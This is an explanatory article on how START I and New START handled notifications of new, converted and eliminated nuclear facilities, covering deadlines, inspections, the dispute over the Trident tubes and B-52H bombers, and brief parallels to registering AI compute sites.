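# Notification of new, converted and eliminated facilities under START I and New START, and its use for AI compute sites

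## What were facility notifications, and what were they for?

START I and New START were arms control treaties that limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia between 1994 and 2026, with a fourteen-month gap between them. Under each treaty, the parties exchanged lists of the places where they based, stored, tested, repaired and destroyed these weapons, and reported changes to the lists by fixed deadlines. A facility notification was one of these reports, a formal message sent in an agreed format when a site had come into use for treaty-limited weapons, changed its function or closed.

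The weapons were land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in Moscow on 31 July 1991. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992 made Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine parties alongside the United States, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). START I entered into force on 5 December 1994 and expired on 5 December 2009. It allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 1,100 of those warheads on mobile ICBMs, which travel by truck or train.

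Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The third limit was meant to restrict "breakout", the rapid return of stored equipment to service. Both parties met the limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). In 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, as it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

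### Why the treaties listed places as well as weapons

A limit on missiles is hard to verify if they may be kept anywhere. The Congressional Research Service report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes rules it calls collateral constraints, which make it easier to judge whether the other side has reduced its weapons but do not themselves reduce any. One such rule requires weapons limited by the treaty to be kept at specified facilities. A single missile at an unlisted site is then evidence of a violation, and the observer does not have to count the whole force.

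New START had a full set of such rules, and the US government's commentary on the treaty, available as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, describes each one. A party could base deployed ICBM launchers only at ICBM bases and deployed bombers only at air bases. Test launchers had to stay at test ranges. Missiles outside their launchers could travel between listed facilities, but no trip could last more than 30 days. As exceptions, mobile launchers could leave their bases for the field and submarines could go to sea, because both sides regarded weapons that an enemy cannot easily find as stabilizing. The shared database therefore distinguished between where an item was "based", its permanent home, and where it was "located" on a given day.

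Location also affected the totals. A nuclear-armed bomber at its air base counted toward all three New START ceilings. The treaty defined the same bomber as non-deployed when it was at a repair plant, so it then counted only toward the ceiling of 800. If a crew took a missile out of its silo for maintenance, both the missile and the silo became non-deployed. Even with a perfect count of bombers and missiles, a party could not have reproduced the other side's totals without knowing where the equipment was.

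Earlier or looser agreements required less. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, came with a simple database of weapon numbers. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no verification provisions and no agreed definition of the warheads it limited. Each side declared whatever number it chose to count, and, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, neither could confirm the other's figure. The Bush administration had argued that START I's verification measures, which were still in force, would be enough. But those measures produced evidence about START I's categories, which did not match the warheads limited by the Moscow Treaty.

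START I required facility coordinates only to the nearest minute of arc, a little under two kilometers of latitude, so two similar-looking facilities could have the same listed coordinates. A party that could not tell them apart had the right to ask, and the other party then had to describe each site in more detail or supply finer coordinates.

### How the parts of verification depended on one another

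The treaties combined a database, notifications, national technical means and on-site inspection. National technical means are a state's own monitoring systems, chiefly reconnaissance satellites, but also radars and electronic surveillance that work from outside the other state's territory. The Congressional Research Service called them the foundation of both regimes. They are the only one of the four that exists without a treaty, since both countries would run their satellites for intelligence anyway. The treaties protected these systems by prohibiting each party from blinding, jamming or destroying the other's. They also prohibited hiding forces in ways that impeded verification, although customary cover at ICBM bases and weather shelters for the weapons remained lawful.

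Before START I, US analysts estimated Soviet missile production by watching the factories by satellite, but they could not watch all the time and had trouble telling whether a vehicle held a treaty-limited missile. According to the official US commentary on START I, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, notifications had two purposes: to help a party understand activities that its satellites detected, and to help it prepare inspections. New START's rule on missile production served the first purpose. A party had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fueled missile left its factory, so that the other side could point a satellite at the gate and see whether the missile came out.

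Each treaty had a database (a Memorandum of Understanding under START I, Part Two of the Protocol under New START) that listed facilities and the items at each. A notification changed an entry, and every six months the parties replaced the whole set of data. Without notifications between these updates, the list would have been out of date most of the time, and an inspector who found an extra missile at a base could not have told whether it was a violation or had legitimately arrived the week before.

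Inspectors checked that each site matched what the database and notifications had already declared and held nothing undeclared. New START gave every missile and heavy bomber under its limits a unique identifier, in effect a serial number, which inspectors could read and compare with the list for that facility. This made it risky to hide uncounted missiles among declared ones. Because test bombers were exempt from inspection, the negotiators limited each side to ten of them.

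The weak point of this arrangement is undeclared sites. New START allowed inspections only at declared facilities and at formerly declared ones, whose closure a party had reported. The parties had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to find any site that had never been declared. The treaty made hiding weapons more expensive, because a cheater would have needed separate buildings, separate maintenance and crews who never mixed with the declared force. The Congressional Research Service thought that these costs, and the doubts a cheater might have about weapons kept in such conditions, would discourage violations, but it also said that no treaty is completely verifiable. The usual American standard was to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond to it.

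### The channel and the commissions

The messages went through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in Washington and one in Moscow. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had proposed "crisis control centers" in 1982. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) links the idea's further progress to the crises of 1983, after which the two senators co-sponsored a Senate resolution on it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement to set up the centers on 15 September 1987, and the centers began work on 1 April 1988. The American center is a round-the-clock office in the State Department, where watch officers translate incoming messages and pass them to the agencies concerned. Its Soviet, later Russian, counterpart was in the Ministry of Defense.

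Despite the name, most of the traffic was routine. By the end of 1988 the centers had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages, nearly all of them under the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. The State Department counted more than 1,800 messages under New START in 2011, the treaty's first year. The centers have also exchanged messages that no treaty required. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, when US forces went to their highest alert, the American center told Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia.

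Each treaty had a commission to handle some of the questions that formal messages left open. START I's was the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START's was the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Much of their work was maintaining the rules. For example, the START I commission agreed that if certain annexes had not changed in six months, a party could send a statement saying so instead of the data. It also added a separate message, no. 153 in the State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol*, just for changes to a facility's boundary on its site diagram.

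The commissions could not impose a resolution. Under New START, either party could raise a concern, and the other had 15 days to reply to a request for a session. If the parties disputed whether a new weapon fell under the treaty, the party deploying it had to try to resolve the matter in the commission but did not have to delay deployment in the meantime.

### A notification, field by field

New START's Annex on Notifications, which the Department of Defense has published, contains a numbered format for each kind of message. Format 3 was the general form for reporting a change in the database and was due within five days of the event. It had the following fields:

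| Field | What the sender entered |
|---|---|
| Identification line | Code of the sending party (ANC or RNC), the prefix SOA for the treaty, the year, the message's running number in that year, and the format number |
| References | Identification lines of notifications about earlier, related events |
| Type and category | The kind of item, with its variant or version if applicable |
| Location of change | Name and coordinates; if applicable, the submarine's name or the launcher's designation and coordinates |
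| Unique identifiers | Serial numbers, with deployed and non-deployed items in separate lists |
| Change in number | A plus or minus sign and a figure, then the total after the change |
| Facility changed | Name and coordinates, if applicable |
| Date of change | Day, month and year |
| Remarks | The reason for the change, if necessary |
| End line | The identification line again |

If the United States reported that a crew had lifted a missile out of its silo for maintenance, and this was the 212th American message of 2015, the first line would read ANC/SOA 15-0212/3. The message would also give the missile type, the name and coordinates of the base, the designation of the silo, the missile's serial number (now in the non-deployed list), the change in the totals and the date. The form had a second block with the same fields, so one message could report more than one change. The other side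 could then correct its own copy of the database.

Messages were numbered in sequence, so a gap would show that one was missing. If a message was unclear, the recipient could request clarification through a set procedure. If a party needed to report something that fitted no format, it could send a general message or take the matter to the commission. There was no public register, though each government could publish data about its own forces. Coordinates, serial numbers and site diagrams stayed confidential unless the commission agreed otherwise.

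### What an AI compute site is

A frontier AI compute site is a data center, or a linked group of data centers, with enough accelerators to train or run the most capable AI models. Accelerators are chips built for the calculations these models require. A large site holds many thousands of them in racks, along with cooling equipment, a power supply that can reach hundreds of megawatts, and a fast internal network that lets the chips work on a single job. To train a model, the accelerators pass data through it for weeks or months and adjust its internal numerical values, constantly exchanging results. Running a finished model does not change those values, and each request uses only a small share of the chips, so an operator can spread this work over many places. The same hardware can often do both. Some AI governance researchers have suggested a register of these sites, for a reason the START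 negotiators would have recognized. A model is a file, which is easy to copy and hard to count, but the sites that produce the most capable models are few, expensive and large enough for a satellite to see.

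## How did a new facility enter the record?

Under START I, a party had to report a new missile depot when missiles were about to arrive, but did not have to announce that it was building one. Section I of the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*, the treaty text with later amendments, set separate deadlines for new facilities in general, missile factories and missile silos. Only the silo deadline ran from construction work.

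### The deadlines

Under the general rule in paragraph 9, a party had to notify the other at least 30 days before a listed item appeared at a new facility or left it. The listed items were ICBMs, SLBMs, their first stages, the solid rocket motors for the first stages of mobile ICBMs, mobile launchers and heavy bombers. The notification gave the facility's name, its coordinates, and its function, stated in the treaty database's categories. An existing building could count as a "new" facility. For example, a forty-year-old army warehouse became one if the database did not list it for missiles and a missile was going there.

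The same 30 days applied when a facility changed category, for example from storage to repair. The paragraph, as START I's commission amended it, also covered a party that wanted to declare a facility before any weapon arrived, in which case notice was due 30 days before the declaration. The amended text joins these alternatives with "or" and has no rule for cases where their dates differ. A party that counted back from the earliest date would have complied under every reading.

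Paragraph 10 required at least 90 days' notice before the first product left a plant that would make ICBMs, SLBMs or their first stages. The notice also gave the type of missile and the planned date of the first departure. According to the official US commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, the longer period let the other side prepare for continuous monitoring. This was the right to keep staff at a factory for mobile ICBMs. The staff could check every departing vehicle or container large enough to hold a missile at a designated gate. Under the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol*, the monitoring party had to give 30 days' notice before its first team arrived, so a 90-day warning left it about 60 days to decide whether to monitor the plant and to choose its team.

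Paragraph 11 required a party to report a new ICBM silo within five days after excavation began, giving the name of the base, the coordinates, the type of missile the silo would hold and the date excavation began. The silo began to count toward the treaty's limits when the excavation and the pouring of concrete were complete, or 12 months after excavation began, whichever came first, so a party could not keep a silo off the count by leaving it almost finished. If excavation began on 1 March 1996, the notification was due by 6 March, and the silo counted from 1 March 1997 at the latest, even if it still had no concrete lining.

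START I limited launchers, and a silo is a launcher, so digging one was already a step toward a larger counted force. A depot, repair shop or air base did not change any total until a weapon was there, so the notification deadline for these sites was based on when weapons arrived. The other side was entitled to the same 30 days' notice whether a depot took one year to build or five. A party could build, equip and staff a depot without ever reporting it, as long as it held no weapons.

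This did little harm to the counting of weapons, but it meant the notifications gave no early warning that a party was adding places to keep them. The nearest substitute was an annual message, due by 1 February, in which each party stated how many weapons it planned to have deployed at the end of that year. Bush and Gorbachev had agreed on it at their summit in June 1990. The plans were not binding and covered weapons, not facilities.

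### From advance notice to declared facility

After announcing a facility in the 30-day notice, a party sent a further message to add it to the database. This message, here called the declaration, fell under the general rule that gave the party five days to report any change in the data. Paragraph 9 refers to the date that a party will specify in the later declaration, so the drafters expected both messages, even though an agreed statement attached to the treaty allowed a single notification for each event.

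The declaration had to state that a site diagram would follow through diplomatic channels within 48 hours. The U.S. State Department's *Annex J to the MOU* required a diagram for each facility open to certain kinds of inspection, including the baseline data and new facility inspections described below. The boundary drawn on the diagram was the boundary of the inspection site, so it determined where inspectors could go. If a facility consisted of separate parcels linked by roads, the roads lay outside the boundary, and inspectors could not examine a truck on one of them until it drove into a parcel. The facility's owner supplied the diagram, and a boundary drawn too tightly could have kept inspectors away from buildings they wanted to see. Annex J set requirements for the diagrams.

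The rule for factories was narrower. The side that owned a new plant had to supply a diagram only if the plant made mobile ICBMs or their first stages, or other missiles or stages at least as large as the smallest mobile ICBM. The other side had the right to inspect such plants for hidden assembly of mobile missiles, and its inspectors would need the diagram.

### The opening list and the sites that came later

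A change notification adds to or subtracts from an earlier figure, so an error in the initial figures would have carried into every later total. START I's Memorandum of Understanding listed each party's forces as of 1 September 1990, more than four years before the treaty entered into force. Each party therefore had 30 days after entry into force to send current figures, which the other could then check on site in baseline data inspections.

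As signed, the treaty allowed baseline data inspections from day 45 to day 165 after entry into force, according to the official US commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. The commission moved the window to days 85 to 205, or 28 February to 28 June 1995. A party could carry out up to ten of these inspections at a time, at different sites, but only one routine inspection at a time in later years.

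When the owner declared a site that was not on the opening list, the site went through the same check, called a new facility inspection. The other party had 60 days to carry it out. It counted with the baseline inspections toward the limit of ten simultaneous inspections, but not toward the annual quota for routine ones.

The 60 days for a new facility inspection ran from the declaration of the site. The commentary's wording, "notification of a new facility", could also mean the advance notice. But under paragraph 4 of Section VII of the Inspection Protocol, these inspections took place at sites that were missing from the opening list and that a party had specified in a notification under the five-day rule, and the 60 days ran from "such notification". The other party could not carry out any other kind of inspection at the site until the new facility inspection had taken place or the 60 days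 had run out.

The list of sites eligible for this procedure left out factories. It included missile and submarine bases, most air bases, test ranges, and facilities for loading, repair, storage, training, and conversion or elimination. A new plant's output was checked by satellite observation and, if the plant made mobile missiles, by continuous monitoring.

### What inspectors did at a new site

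The inspecting party had to give at least 16 hours' notice before its team landed, listing the inspectors' names and the point of entry but not the site to be inspected. Between 4 and 48 hours after arrival, the team leader named the site and the type of inspection. Within an hour after the time set for naming it, the site had to keep missiles, mobile launchers, and any container or closed vehicle large enough to hold a listed item from leaving. The hosts had nine hours from that set time to bring the team to the site.

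At the site, an escort told the team leader how many items of each type were present and handed over a copy of the site diagram marked with their locations. In doing so, the hosts also declared that there were no other items, and they had to satisfy the inspectors on both points. Up to ten inspectors then counted the declared items and looked for undeclared ones. They could stand at exits, patrol the perimeter, and examine any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold an item on their list, meaning that each of its dimensions was at least 97 percent of the item's. The inspectors could not use cameras, but if they had a question about an object or a building, they could have an escort take two photographs, one for each side.

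The negotiators had argued over how small an object the inspectors could look for. Someone might ship the solid rocket motor of a mobile missile to a hidden assembly site, and a motor is shorter than the finished first stage. The Soviet delegation accepted the motor of its SS-25 missile as the size standard for Soviet missile facilities, but for what it called political reasons, it would not let the treaty say that inspectors were searching for motors. The protocol refers instead to an "agreed percentage" of the first stage's length, and the parties never wrote down the percentage.

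A first inspection was more thorough than a later routine one. It could run past the standard 24 hours if the team needed more time. At a base for truck-mounted missiles, the inspectors could visit every restricted area, the small zones where launchers had to be based. On a routine visit they chose one restricted area, along with the maintenance facility. The hosts had 18 hours from the start of a first inspection to bring absent launchers back. At a new air base, they had to recall bombers that were away, except those that could not fly or were stationed abroad, a duty that did not apply to routine visits.

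### A storage depot, day by day

Suppose Russia had finished an ICBM storage depot in 1997, received the first missile there on day 0, and used all the time the treaty allowed for notification. The depot would have become a declared facility on day 0.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| Before day −30 | Russia builds the depot and sends no message about it |
| −30 | Last day for the advance notice, with the depot's name, function and coordinates |
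| 0 | The first missile arrives |
| 2 | Last day to report the missile's journey: type, places of departure and arrival, dates and mode of transport |
| 5 | Last day for the declaration that enters the depot in the database |
| 7 | Last day for the site diagram |
| 65 | Last day for a US new facility inspection |
| 66 | The depot becomes open to routine inspections even if the United States skipped the first one |

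If Russia had sent the declaration on day 0, the right to a new facility inspection would have ended on day 60. If the 60 days had instead run from the advance notice, they would have ended on day 30, and half would have passed before there was a missile to count.

The advance notice gave the United States a month to point a satellite at the depot and watch the first arrival. It also made concealment riskier. If a satellite had photographed a missile at the depot on day 0 and no notice had come, Russia could not have replied that the notice was on its way, because it would already have been 30 days late.

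### What New START dropped

New START kept the database and the five-day rule but dropped most of the special procedure for new sites. Each party sent its initial data within 45 days of entry into force, and no separate baseline inspections followed. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010), the United States did not need them because START I inspections between 1994 and 2009 had already supplied baseline data on Russian facilities.

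New START also dropped the advance notice of a new facility from its data notifications, which are in Section II of Part Four of the Protocol. *New START ABA*, the US commentary published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, goes through the section's paragraphs, which cover the opening data, the six-monthly revisions, changes within five days, prototypes and new types of missile, transfers of submarine missiles to or from another state (in practice the United Kingdom), and questions about new kinds of arms. None requires notice before a facility opens. The treaty still required advance notice of some other events, including 48 hours' notice before a missile left a factory and 30 days' notice before a party began to convert or eliminate a weapon.

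A new depot would therefore have entered the record through the five-day rule alone. In the example, the United States would have first heard about the site 35 days later, on day 5 instead of day −30. A photograph of a missile at an unknown depot on day 0 would also have been weaker evidence, because Russia would still have had five days to report it.

The five-day rule also applied to silos, but from a later starting point. Under New START (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*), a silo became subject to the treaty when its door was "first installed and closed". That clause has no equivalent to START I's limit of 12 months from the start of digging. The US commentary lists the construction of a new silo among the events that a party had to report within five days, but it does not specify a stage of construction. The duty probably arose once the door was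 in place, not at the start of excavation, because the rule applied to events that changed the database and a silo became subject to the treaty only at that point. If so, the other party would have had to find the early digging by satellite, without a notification.

New START also had no separate inspection for new facilities, so a team that wanted to see a new depot had to use one of the 18 inspections the treaty allowed each year across all sites.

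### The argument over the lighter rules

These changes became part of the Senate debate over ratification. In the Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), a group of critics called the New START Working Group complained that the negotiators had "substantially reduced" data exchanges and notifications and had cut START I's twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition to two kinds of inspection. The group also objected that a site now had 24 hours to prepare after inspectors named it, up from nine under START I. It believed a smaller arsenal needed stricter checks because a given number of hidden weapons would matter more.

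The critics' more basic objection was that data exchanges verify nothing by themselves, and that a cheating party would not accurately report the activity it was hiding. This is true, but it applies equally to START I. A party with a secret depot would have skipped the 30-day notice as readily as the five-day one. The longer notice would only have left it with fewer excuses if a satellite had found the depot.

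Heritage's evidence of Russian cheating has a similar limitation. In 2005 the State Department reported that Russia kept SS-25 launchers outside their declared areas for long periods, in violation of START I. Russia eventually agreed to inspections there. Heritage concluded that Russia could operate mobile missiles from sites unlike its normal bases and that weaker rules would make a hidden force more feasible. But the violation happened while START I's advance notices and new facility inspections were in force, so it supports the general worry about mobile missiles better than the case for those two rules.

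The group also objected that each party chose the category under which it listed a facility. New START exempted mobile launchers at maintenance facilities from the inspections that counted warheads, and the critics warned that Russia might list missile bases as maintenance facilities, which would exempt many of its warheads from those inspections. This was a prediction, made in June 2010 when the database was still empty. Any such register has to deal with the problem that the owner's description of a site can determine how closely others may inspect it.

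Defenders replied that the new regime still collected the necessary information, with less effort. The Union of Concerned Scientists cited Defense Secretary Robert Gates's testimony that the inspections would supply all the data needed to verify compliance while reducing the burden on the American forces hosting them. US inspectors would cover 35 Russian facilities, compared with around 70 in Russia and other former Soviet republics under START I. The group argued that 18 inspections a year for 35 sites gave better coverage than 28 for 70, and that some of the new inspections combined two formerly separate visits. Defenders also considered the unique identifiers an improvement, since START I had required them only for mobile ICBMs. The Congressional Research Service, which took no side, described the regime as less costly and complex than START I's.

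The defenders' figures support their case better for old sites than for new ones. START I's 28 annual inspections consisted of 15 routine and suspect-site visits, 10 warhead counts and 3 visits to closed facilities. New facility inspections were additional to the 28, so the comparison with New START's 18 leaves them out. Data gathered up to 2009 also could not serve as a baseline for a depot that opened in 2013. The omission was tolerable because the number of Russian facilities had halved since START I, which gave the United States less reason to expect many new sites that would each need a first inspection.

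## How were conversions and closures reported and confirmed?

New START required only one notification when a party opened a missile depot, but three when it destroyed or converted a weapon: one before the work, one after it began and one after it ended. The extra notifications were required because a party that falsely claimed to have destroyed a silo would keep a usable launcher outside the treaty's ceilings, whereas it had no reason to claim missiles it did not have.

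A party could take a weapon off the count by eliminating or converting it. Elimination made the weapon inoperable, for example by cutting the wing off a bomber. Conversion left the weapon in existence but unable to do the job that the treaty limited. A bomber converted to carry only conventional weapons, for example, could keep flying. Parties could also convert a launcher to take another type of missile, but the launcher then stayed on the count.

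### The three notifications

According to the US commentary published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, each party sent a plan by 20 January with the numbers and types of arms it expected to convert or eliminate that year. It then had to send a notice of intent at least 30 days before starting work on an item, a notice within five days of the start that specified the procedure, and a notice of completion within five days of finishing. One message could cover several items, but it had to give the date for each.

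After one side completed a conversion or closure, the other had a limited time to check it. If the check required a visit, inspectors usually had 30 days from the completion notice. If a satellite could make the check, the owner usually had to leave the remains in the open for 60 days. An eliminated silo was subject to both checks.

Suppose Russia had eliminated a silo in 2013 with 20 days of demolition, and had sent each notice on the last permitted day:

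| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −30 | Last day for the notice of intent |
| 0 | Demolition begins |
| 5 | Last day for the notice of the start, with the procedure |
| 20 | Demolition ends |
| 25 | Last day for the notice of completion |
| 55 | Last day for a US inspection |
| 80 | Last day on which the site must stay visible to satellites |

The silo was no longer counted once Russia had finished the work and sent the completion notice. Russia did not have to wait for an inspection or for the United States to accept the result. But it could level the ground only after the 60 days were over or American inspectors had finished their visit, whichever came first.

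The visit was a Type Two inspection, the New START category that covered non-deployed, converted or eliminated arms and closed facilities. It counted toward an annual quota of eight. It could last 12 hours, or up to 20 if the team leader and the escort agreed. Inspectors could look only at the eliminated silos on the base, so a party could destroy some of its silos without exposing its remaining missiles.

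Under START I, inspectors had no right to visit a silo to confirm its elimination because satellites could follow the whole process, according to the US government's legal analysis of the treaty's conversion and elimination rules, published as *START I*. Before starting, the owner had to move missiles, shipping containers and support equipment at least 1,000 meters away to make the satellite pictures easier to interpret. The work officially began when the silo door was open or gone. The owner then had 180 days to finish and had to leave the hole unfilled for 90 days afterward. In the example, the hole would have stayed open until day 110. New START shortened the 90-day period by a month but gave the other side the right to visit.

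### What counted as destroyed

The standards specified which part of a weapon the owner had to break and, in some cases, where to cut it. New START's main ones were as follows:

| Item | What the owner had to do | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silo, eliminated | Excavate it to at least 8 meters, blow it up to at least 6 meters, fill it in, or use a procedure of the owner's own | Satellites for 60 days; inspection within 30 days |
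| Solid-fuel missile, eliminated | Blow up the first-stage motor, or remove its fuel and then wreck the empty case | Inspection within 30 days and satellites, unless the owner blew up the motor |
| Heavy bomber, eliminated | Cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, away from assembly joints | Satellites for 60 days |
| Heavy bomber, converted | Alter the external attachments for weapons, or use another listed procedure or one of the owner's own | Bomber grounded at a viewing site; inspection within 30 days |
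| Submarine launch tube, converted | Make it too short or narrow for a missile, remove critical parts, or use a procedure of the owner's own | Submarine kept available at its base; inspection within 30 days |

The rule about assembly joints prevented mechanics from taking a bomber apart at its joints and later putting it back together. The START I negotiators knew of a similar case under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, in which Soviet workers had eliminated launch vehicles for the SS-23 missile and then welded the cut sections back onto some of them. The Soviet Union wanted to use old military trucks in the civilian economy, so START I let it keep them on stricter terms. According to the *START I* analysis, crews had to destroy the leveling supports and the mechanism that raised and launched the missile, and shorten the chassis by at least 0.78 meters. They were not allowed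 to reattach the pieces.

New START considerably relaxed the older rules for solid-fuel missiles. Under START I, inspectors measured each mobile missile to be eliminated, read its serial number and watched its destruction. The owner had to destroy all the stages, along with the nozzles, motor cases and several other parts. The Soviet side would not agree to take missiles out of their launch canisters for the inspectors. It said the solid fuel became dangerous outside a controlled environment, and it regarded the canister as an inseparable part of the missile. If the inspectors could not tell what type of missile was inside, the hosts had to resolve the question, for example by letting them look through a maintenance hatch or by cutting an opening.

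Under New START, a party eliminating a solid-fuel missile had to destroy only the first-stage motor, and inspectors saw the remains. If the party burned out the fuel, it then had to cut the motor case in two or make a hole in it at least a meter across. If it washed out the fuel, it had to crush, flatten or halve the case. If it blew up the motor, it only had to send the completion notice afterward. For liquid-fuel missiles, a party could choose any method that left the missile inoperable, as long as it named the method in the start notice.

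A party also had to show only some of the solid-fuel missiles and mobile launchers it destroyed. Twice a year, it gathered the remains of about a quarter of each type scheduled for elimination that year. According to the commentary, this gave the other party a chance to inspect at least half of each. If Russia had planned to destroy 40 mobile launchers in a year, American inspectors could have seen about 20 of them in two visits. The completion notice for missiles listed serial numbers, which inspectors could compare with those on the remains.

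The Congressional Research Service called New START's conversion and elimination provisions "far less demanding" than START I's. This is fair for mobile missiles but not for silos, where New START added the inspection that START I lacked. The easing was intentional, as the two presidents had asked for a simpler and cheaper verification system, and Russia had reportedly complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under START I.

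Parties could also remove missiles from the count by launching them or by firing the first stage on a test stand. According to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the United States eliminated six Minuteman III ICBMs and the first stages of eight Trident II submarine missiles in 2024. Of these fourteen, three were launched in tests, six were used in static tests or firings, and only five went through the elimination procedures described above.

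The three notifications had stopped by then. Russia stopped sending all treaty notifications on 28 February 2023, and the United States began withholding its own on 1 June. The US State Department could give no details of Russian reductions in 2024. It described the missing notifications as a principal means of learning about Russian conversions and eliminations. Satellite images could still have shown a demolished silo, but without notice of the time and place, analysts had to find the work themselves and judge whether it was a demolition or a repair.

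### The first converted item

Conversion is harder to check than elimination because a converted item still exists and may look almost the same as before. New START therefore required an exhibition when a party converted the first item of each type of launcher or heavy bomber. The owner showed the item on site and pointed out the features that distinguished it from an unconverted one. Inspectors used those features to check later conversions, so they did not need a new explanation for each one.

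Later inspections could check whether a party had reversed a conversion. During a Type One inspection, the kind used at operational bases, a team at a submarine base could ask to see converted launch tubes. If an air base had both nuclear and converted bombers of the same type, the team could choose up to two converted ones to examine. According to the commentary, a party could reconvert a launch tube as long as it declared the tube as a launcher again. The drafters therefore expected some conversions to be reversible and relied on repeated inspections to detect undeclared reversals.

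A party could also devise its own conversion procedure. It had to describe the new method within five days of starting work. If the other side had a question, the two would discuss it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, and the party converting the item could keep using the method during the discussion. That party then had to demonstrate the method, which it could do with drawings and photographs unless the two sides agreed on a site visit. It also had to exhibit the first converted item.

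### The dispute over Trident tubes and B-52H bombers

The United States relied on conversion to meet New START's ceiling of 800 launchers and bombers. The Navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, which removed 56 tubes from the count and left 280. In 2017, the Federation of American Scientists estimated that nine submarines were finished and that the Navy still had 20 tubes to disable on the other five. The Air Force converted 41 B-52H bombers to conventional weapons. It kept 66 nuclear bombers (20 B-2As and 46 B-52Hs), according to the Federation's *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*. In *New START Data*, the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen (2017) attributed the latest American reductions to these two programs, which brought the total to exactly 800.

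Russia did not accept all of the US conversions. *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty*, from the state news agency TASS, quotes a Russian Foreign Ministry statement of 27 February 2018. The ministry said the United States had reached the limits partly by "unilaterally excluding" the 56 launch tubes and 41 bombers. It cited the clause that required a conversion to make a launcher or bomber incapable of its nuclear role, and said Russia could not confirm that the conversions had done so. It also objected that the United States had reclassified four "silo training launchers" as "training silos", a category that did not exist in the treaty.

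These 101 items mattered for only one of the three ceilings. The Arms Control Association reported the totals that the United States announced for the February 2018 deadline. They are in the third column below, and the last column adds the contested items back:

| Limited item | Ceiling | US total | With the contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 652 | Up to 693 |
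| Warheads | 1,550 | 1,350 | Up to 1,391 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 901 |

The tubes contained no missiles, so even by Russia's count they were non-deployed launchers. The bombers could have added at most 41 to both the deployed total and the warhead total, because the treaty counted one warhead per deployed bomber. Russia therefore accused the United States of keeping about an eighth more launchers and bombers than the treaty allowed, but did not claim that it had too many weapons ready for use.

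The underlying objection was that the United States could reverse the conversions. The Navy had reportedly disabled each missile tube by removing the gas generator, which pushes the missile out, and bolting the cover shut. A shipyard could presumably put the generator back and remove the bolts. Technicians could also, in principle, reinstall the equipment for nuclear weapons on the converted bombers. The United States reportedly replied that the treaty did not require irreversible conversion and that Russian inspectors could keep checking the tubes.

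The treaty supports the American position that conversions did not have to be irreversible. It required a conversion to make the launcher incapable of firing a missile, and it included a right to check for reconversion, which would have been unnecessary if every conversion had been permanent. It also listed removing critical parts as one method of converting launch tubes. But the same clause required a procedure whose results the other party could confirm, and Russia could argue that a missing generator showed only that the tube could not launch a missile on the day of the inspection.

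Russia's stronger argument concerns the ceiling of 800, which was meant to limit breakout from stored equipment. If the Navy could restore a converted tube with modest work, the tube posed much the same risk as an empty one that still counted toward the ceiling. The risk depended on how long restoration would take and whether Russia would notice it in time, and New START set no minimum for the restoration time or the warning Russia would have.

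The American answer also depended on inspections continuing. Once they stopped, Russia could no longer look into the tubes, and a reversible conversion was worth much less to it than concrete or a narrower tube would have been. (A data center that its owner says no longer trains AI models would raise the same question, if the hardware stayed in place.)

### Why the procedure did not settle it

The notification schedule gave the other party little chance to object before work began. The notice of intent did not have to describe the method, so the other party might first learn of it from the start notice, up to five days after work had begun. If it requested a commission session that day, the reply was due within another 15 days. In the silo example, demolition would have ended on the day the reply arrived. A party converting 56 launch tubes over several years would have had time to discuss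 the early ones before finishing the rest, but it did not have to wait.

Removing a gas generator could count either as the listed procedure of removing critical parts or as a method the Navy had devised itself. In both cases, the converting party chose the method. If the other side questioned the method, the converting party had to demonstrate it but did not have to convince the other side. The commission could not impose a resolution, so a tube that one side had removed from the count remained uncounted even if the other side objected.

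The dispute over the four silos was about a definition. New START defined a silo training launcher as a full-scale launcher used for training, and the United States reportedly argued that its training silos did not meet the definition because they could not launch a missile. This is a reasonable reading of "full-scale", but the United States had reportedly declared the same silos as training launchers under START I. Under that treaty, eliminating a training launcher required removing or destroying the silo door and the structure at the top of the silo. Under New START, the United States took the silos off the count by interpreting the definition, so there was no physical work to notify or inspect. Russia could have checked the American claim by visiting a silo to see whether it had working launch equipment, so this part of the dispute looks easier to resolve than the part about launch tubes.

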